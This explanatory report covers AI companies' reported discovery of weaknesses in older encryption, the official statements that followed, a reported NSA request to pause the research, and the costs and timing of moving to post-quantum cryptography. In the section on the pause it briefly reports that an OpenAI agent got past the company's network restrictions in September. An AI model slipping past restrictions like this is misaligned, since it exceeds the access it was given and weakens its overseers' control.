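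Anthropic had shown the results two weeks earlier to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that as the puzzles get bigger, an attacker's work grows much more slowly than cryptographers had believed, but it starts from an enormous base. As a simplified example, an attack that takes 2²⁰⁰ × n² steps grows far more slowly than one that takes 2ⁿ steps, but it takes more steps until n reaches about 216. At the sizes in use today, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already impossible to carry out.

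CIRG expected the attack to improve soon but still recommended continuing the move to the new standards. A quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources, so anyone who delayed because of the lattice papers would keep the weaker protection.

### Five days of statements

On 2 December the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies assessed that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography", but said industry and government should upgrade quickly.

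The same day, in its own release, the NSA told the people who own, run and supply national security systems, such as classified and military networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said the discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, presented "a significant threat". Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the government's advice in a two-sentence statement.

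British officials sounded calmer. They confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed but kept their timetable, under which organizations should finish their highest priorities by 1 January 2031. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told organizations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up and recommended "a measured approach" for most others (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

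On 3 December the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian encryption standards, asked for "both urgency and care". NIST (2026) had assessed Anthropic's published results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also promised an earlier timetable for retiring the old standards. That timetable had not appeared as of 7 December, according to Reviery's *One December week of post-quantum statements, and what they leave out* (2026).

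On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave their own account of their private findings. They said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws, they said, were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect the new standards, had no connection with the lattice papers, and were not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies had planned to replace their own encryption over several years, but now intended to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems.

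### The reported request for a pause

Meanwhile, the New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency, according to a summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

Reuters reported more details on 6 December, in a story Geo News carried as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Its two anonymous sources said Google had also paused, in November, and one said Anthropic had been waiting since October. The NSA was considering three rules. People doing sensitive cryptography work at AI companies would need security clearances, the agency would get a "first look" at significant findings, and companies would limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses.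 Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them.

The NSA did not answer Reuters' questions, but *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on 8 December the agency disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI. The companies' joint statement mentioned restricted access to the findings and new safeguards on their models, but no pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closest to confirming a pause when he said on a podcast that the government had "correctly" decided to make the decisions about how to conduct such sensitive research. Some kind of request seems likely, since several news organizations reported it, though they may have relied on the same few people. VandeHei was unsure whether every company had complied.

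### What outsiders know about the weakness

Nobody has announced which encryption is affected or how much computing an attack would take. Most web encryption uses RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, or elliptic curves, which rely on a different problem in number theory. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects some early guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, thought 256-bit elliptic curves were probably much weaker than people had believed. He also thought the attack ran on ordinary computers, because officials hadn't mentioned any major advance in quantum computing.

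The NSA's advice is weak evidence for the first of these guesses. It tells operators to remove several common methods, but Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that none of them had been approved for national security systems. The advice is more informative about RSA, because it suggests that a version with larger, 3,072-bit keys may serve as a stopgap. An agency that knew of a practical attack on RSA would be unlikely to recommend it for classified networks. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, nevertheless told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. He had received a briefing, but his company also sells protection of this kind.

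*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that Bruce Schneier, a well-known cryptographer, heard from a source he trusted that a common 256-bit curve was "broken". Schneier warned that cryptographers use the word differently from other people. An attack on such a curve should take about 2¹²⁸ steps, and most cryptographers would call the curve broken if someone found an attack that took 2¹⁰⁰. The new attack would be 268 million times faster, but a computer performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to complete it. The same computer could complete an attack that took 2⁸⁰ steps in two weeks.

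The companies' belief that they could break encryption with enough computing power is also ambiguous. They may have an attack that is still too expensive to run, in which case a rich government that stole it could perhaps use it soon. Or they may mean that their AI could find a better attack if it worked for longer, in which case there is no complete attack to steal yet.

Outsiders can also learn from how informed organizations behave. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what they found, brought their own replacement dates forward by years. Cloudflare moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027. But British officials, who also knew of the discovery, did not change their dates. AI companies are unusually attractive to attackers and have plenty of engineers, so their haste is only a modest reason for a hospital or a shop to copy their schedule.

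### Replacement takes years, and the deadline is unknown

An executive order in June had already set deadlines for the US government. According to Matishak and Martin, the most important systems must use post-quantum methods to agree on keys by 2030 and to sign data by 2031, and agencies have until 2035 to finish everything. But Otto reports that the order moved the final federal deadline from 2035 to 2030. Depending on which report is right, agencies have either nine years or four to convert their less important systems.

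Nobody can say when an attack will become practical, but we can use Mosca's inequality to work out how much would be exposed for each possible date if spies are already storing encrypted messages. The table assumes messages must stay secret for five years. It shows how many years' worth of messages, counting from the start of 2027, an attacker could read before their five years are up.

| New methods in place by | Attack practical at the end of 2028 | At the end of 2032 | At the end of 2038 |
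|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of 2027 (Anthropic and OpenAI) | Half a year | None | None |
| End of 2030 (most important US government systems) | 4 years | 3 years | None |
| End of 2035 (remaining US government systems) | 9 years | 8 years | 2 years |

If an attack arrives in 2032, a system that finishes upgrading its encryption by the end of 2030 will be ready two years early but will still have three years of secrets exposed. Only messages that someone has copied are at risk, so an embassy has more reason to worry than a bakery, whose messages are less likely to be copied.

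Signatures raise a different problem. Devices use them to check that software updates are genuine, so an attacker who could forge one could install anything. A future attack can't install false updates in the past, which is one reason the order allows an extra year for signatures. But the NSA warns that some equipment has a built-in method of checking signatures that may be impossible to change after purchase. Such a device bought in 2027 and kept for ten years would still accept the old signatures in 2037. An agency can next avoid this problem when it places the order. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems have to use quantum-resistant methods.

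### Steps worth taking either way

The NSA recommends starting with an inventory of where an organization uses encryption, then assessing the risks and deciding what to replace first. This work is useful if the AI companies' discovery turns out to be serious, if quantum computers arrive first, or if someone finds a flaw in the new standards. If a company must spend $200,000 on the inventory before 2030 anyway, doing it three years early costs only the interest, about $31,500 at 5% a year.

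Buyers can require post-quantum methods in new contracts and ask their cloud providers when they will switch. They can also insist on systems that let engineers replace one encryption method without rebuilding everything else. Both CIRG and Ben-Sasson (2026, *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*) recommend such designs. Ben-Sasson heads the cryptography company StarkWare and has spent years developing an alternative to lattices, so he has an interest in customers being able to switch, but the advice does not depend on his alternative being better.

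CIRG also encourages hybrids, which combine two methods so that an attacker must break both. If each method had an independent 5% chance of failing over ten years, the chance of both failing would be 0.25%. A common hybrid pairs ML-KEM with a 256-bit elliptic curve. If Valsorda is right about those curves, the curve may add little protection, but the hybrid would still be as strong as ML-KEM alone.

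Soghoian, an independent security expert, fears that a crash program to replace everything would be like the Y2K repairs without the years of planning and testing, and that the updates themselves would take important systems offline. Suppose that finishing in 2027 instead of 2030 would cost a company an extra $5 million and avert a $100 million loss if a practical attack arrived in between. The rush would be worthwhile if the chance of that loss were above 5%. A bank that handles large payments might reasonably put the chance higher than that, but many firms have no secrets that anyone would spend a lot of money to read. They can begin the cheap work now and wait for NIST's timetable before paying to finish sooner.

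### What a research pause would gain and lose

Shafi Goldwasser, a professor at MIT who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, made the best-known argument against slowing research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, wants AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers to coordinate more closely, and to disclose discoveries carefully when defenders need time, but she opposes slowing the research itself. People trust encryption because experts have spent decades trying to break it in the open. Mathematics also cannot be kept within one country or a few companies, so a pause at home would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses.

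She states in her article that she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells products for homomorphic encryption, a way to calculate with data while it remains encrypted. These products generally rely on lattices, so she has a commercial reason to reassure readers about the lattice papers, though CIRG's assessment agrees with hers. Her interest is less of a problem for her argument about research, because unrestricted research might produce an attack that hurts her company. Anthropic and OpenAI, which quoted that argument in their joint statement, also have an interest in it because they would benefit from being free to continue.

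The strongest case for a pause is that defenders cannot replace encryption as quickly as they patch ordinary software. Further research could make an attack easier next month, while most defenders would still have to replace their encryption. Until they finish, a foreign intelligence service could benefit from stealing each improvement to the attack. VandeHei reports that some US officials fear China could do this, and notes that the companies are responsible for their own security. The fear is reasonable after September, when one of OpenAI's agents got past the company's network restrictions.

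The value of a pause depends mainly on how likely rivals are to find an attack by themselves. Suppose a foreign service has a 20% chance of doing so in the next year and, if American companies keep working, a 10% chance of stealing an attack from them. Existing findings could still leak during a pause, but the chance of theft would fall to 2%. The service's overall chance of getting an attack would then fall from 28% to 21.6%. If it had an 80% chance of finding one unaided, a pause would reduce its overall chance only from 82% to 80.4%. Goldwasser is right that a pause can't stop rivals, but it could still be worth having if they are well behind.

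One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only about 90 days behind American ones. Researchers who stop also cannot find out which old methods are safe enough to use in the meantime, or whether the new standards have flaws. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that experts outside the companies strongly oppose the proposed controls. Foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified that work.

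The NSA would also have a conflict of interest if it decided what happened to new findings. It protects American systems, but it also breaks foreign codes, and it can't use a weakness for spying once everyone has repaired it. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about some of these weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. He thinks NIST should speak for the government, and that outside cryptographers should receive briefings and be free to discuss them.

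A narrower pause would be easier to defend than the one reported in the news. Companies could stop improving attacks on encryption that people still use and keep existing findings on isolated machines, while continuing to test the new standards. The government could publish an end date without revealing anything about the mathematics, and an independent panel with security clearances could decide on any extension. As reported, the NSA's request has no public end date and no test for when work can resume, so it is more like the open-ended suspension of virus research in 2025 than the recombinant DNA pause of 1974.

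### Two true statements that confused people

"No immediate threat" refers to how soon harm could occur, while "urgent to begin" also takes into account how long the response will take. If an attack is seven years away and replacing the encryption takes six, nobody is in danger this week, but everyone must start within a year. The two official messages of 2 December also had different audiences. The NSA's was for networks whose secrets may have to last for decades, while the joint statement was for the whole country. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, reconciled them by calling the matter a strategic priority rather than a tactical emergency.

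The agencies did not do this themselves. One document played the danger down, another played it up, and neither named the affected encryption. Because the lattice papers had come out two days earlier, many people assumed the warnings were about them. Otto linked the NSA's advice to the papers, and Matishak and Martin wrote that the connection was unclear. NIST then mentioned Anthropic's reports and the NSA's in one sentence and expressed confidence in the new standards, without saying whether the undisclosed discoveries were a separate matter. Anyone who believed the NSA was worried about lattices might have put off adopting the lattice standards, which was the opposite of what the NSA wanted. Anthropic and OpenAI did not publicly rule out the connection until 5 December.

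Rumours spread. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that by 3 December experts were urging calm and pointing out that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply in price. Tsai notes that on the same day, the owners of four bitcoin wallets untouched since the currency's first year moved their coins to newer kinds of address.

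A single notice on 2 December could have prevented much of this:

- AI companies have found a weakness in some of the older encryption now in use. We are not yet naming it, to give defenders time.
- The weakness has nothing to do with the lattice papers that Anthropic published on Monday, and it does not affect the new standards.
- We do not expect it to cause widespread harm soon, but replacing encryption takes years.
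- Every organization should list where it uses the older encryption by the end of March. Operators of classified networks should begin replacing it now.
- We will publish a new timetable, or explain why it is late, by 15 January.

Within five days, the government and the companies had made all of these points except the dates and the reason for secrecy, but in several separate documents. According to VandeHei, the warning came out sooner than even the companies had expected, which may explain the poor coordination. A date for the next update would have been especially useful, because people who know when to expect news have less reason to act on rumours.

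Officials could also have named the encryption they were worried about. That would have helped defenders decide what to replace first, but it would also have shown rival codebreakers where to look. The case for naming it has grown stronger since Valsorda and Schneier publicly pointed to 256-bit curves. If they are right, keeping the name secret now protects very little, although keeping the method secret may still protect a great deal. If they are wrong, organizations may be spending money on the wrong repairs, and officials could correct the mistake without describing the attack.

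### What depends on unpublished facts

An organization has enough information to begin an inventory and change its purchasing rules. Other decisions depend on information that the companies and the government have not disclosed.

| Undisclosed fact | If the answer is reassuring | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Which methods are weak | Only some elliptic curves are, so RSA with long keys can fill in for a few years | RSA is weak too, so there is no good stopgap and more organizations should pay for speed |
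| How much computing an attack takes | More than any government could afford, so the 2030 and 2031 dates may be early enough | A large state could pay for it within a few years, so those dates are too late for important secrets |
| Whether anyone else has found the weakness | Nobody has, so secrecy and a short pause protect people | A rival already has it, so secrecy mostly keeps defenders uninformed |
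| How well the companies guard their findings | A thief would have great difficulty, so research can continue with little added risk | A capable spy could copy them, so work on attacks should stop until security improves |

Insiders could settle some of these questions for themselves, but nobody can be sure what a rival has found. NIST's promised timetable may give outsiders part of the answer. If NIST schedules 256-bit elliptic curves for retirement years before RSA, that will be good reason to think Valsorda guessed correctly. If it moves both dates close to the present, the stopgap is probably weaker than the NSA's advice implied.
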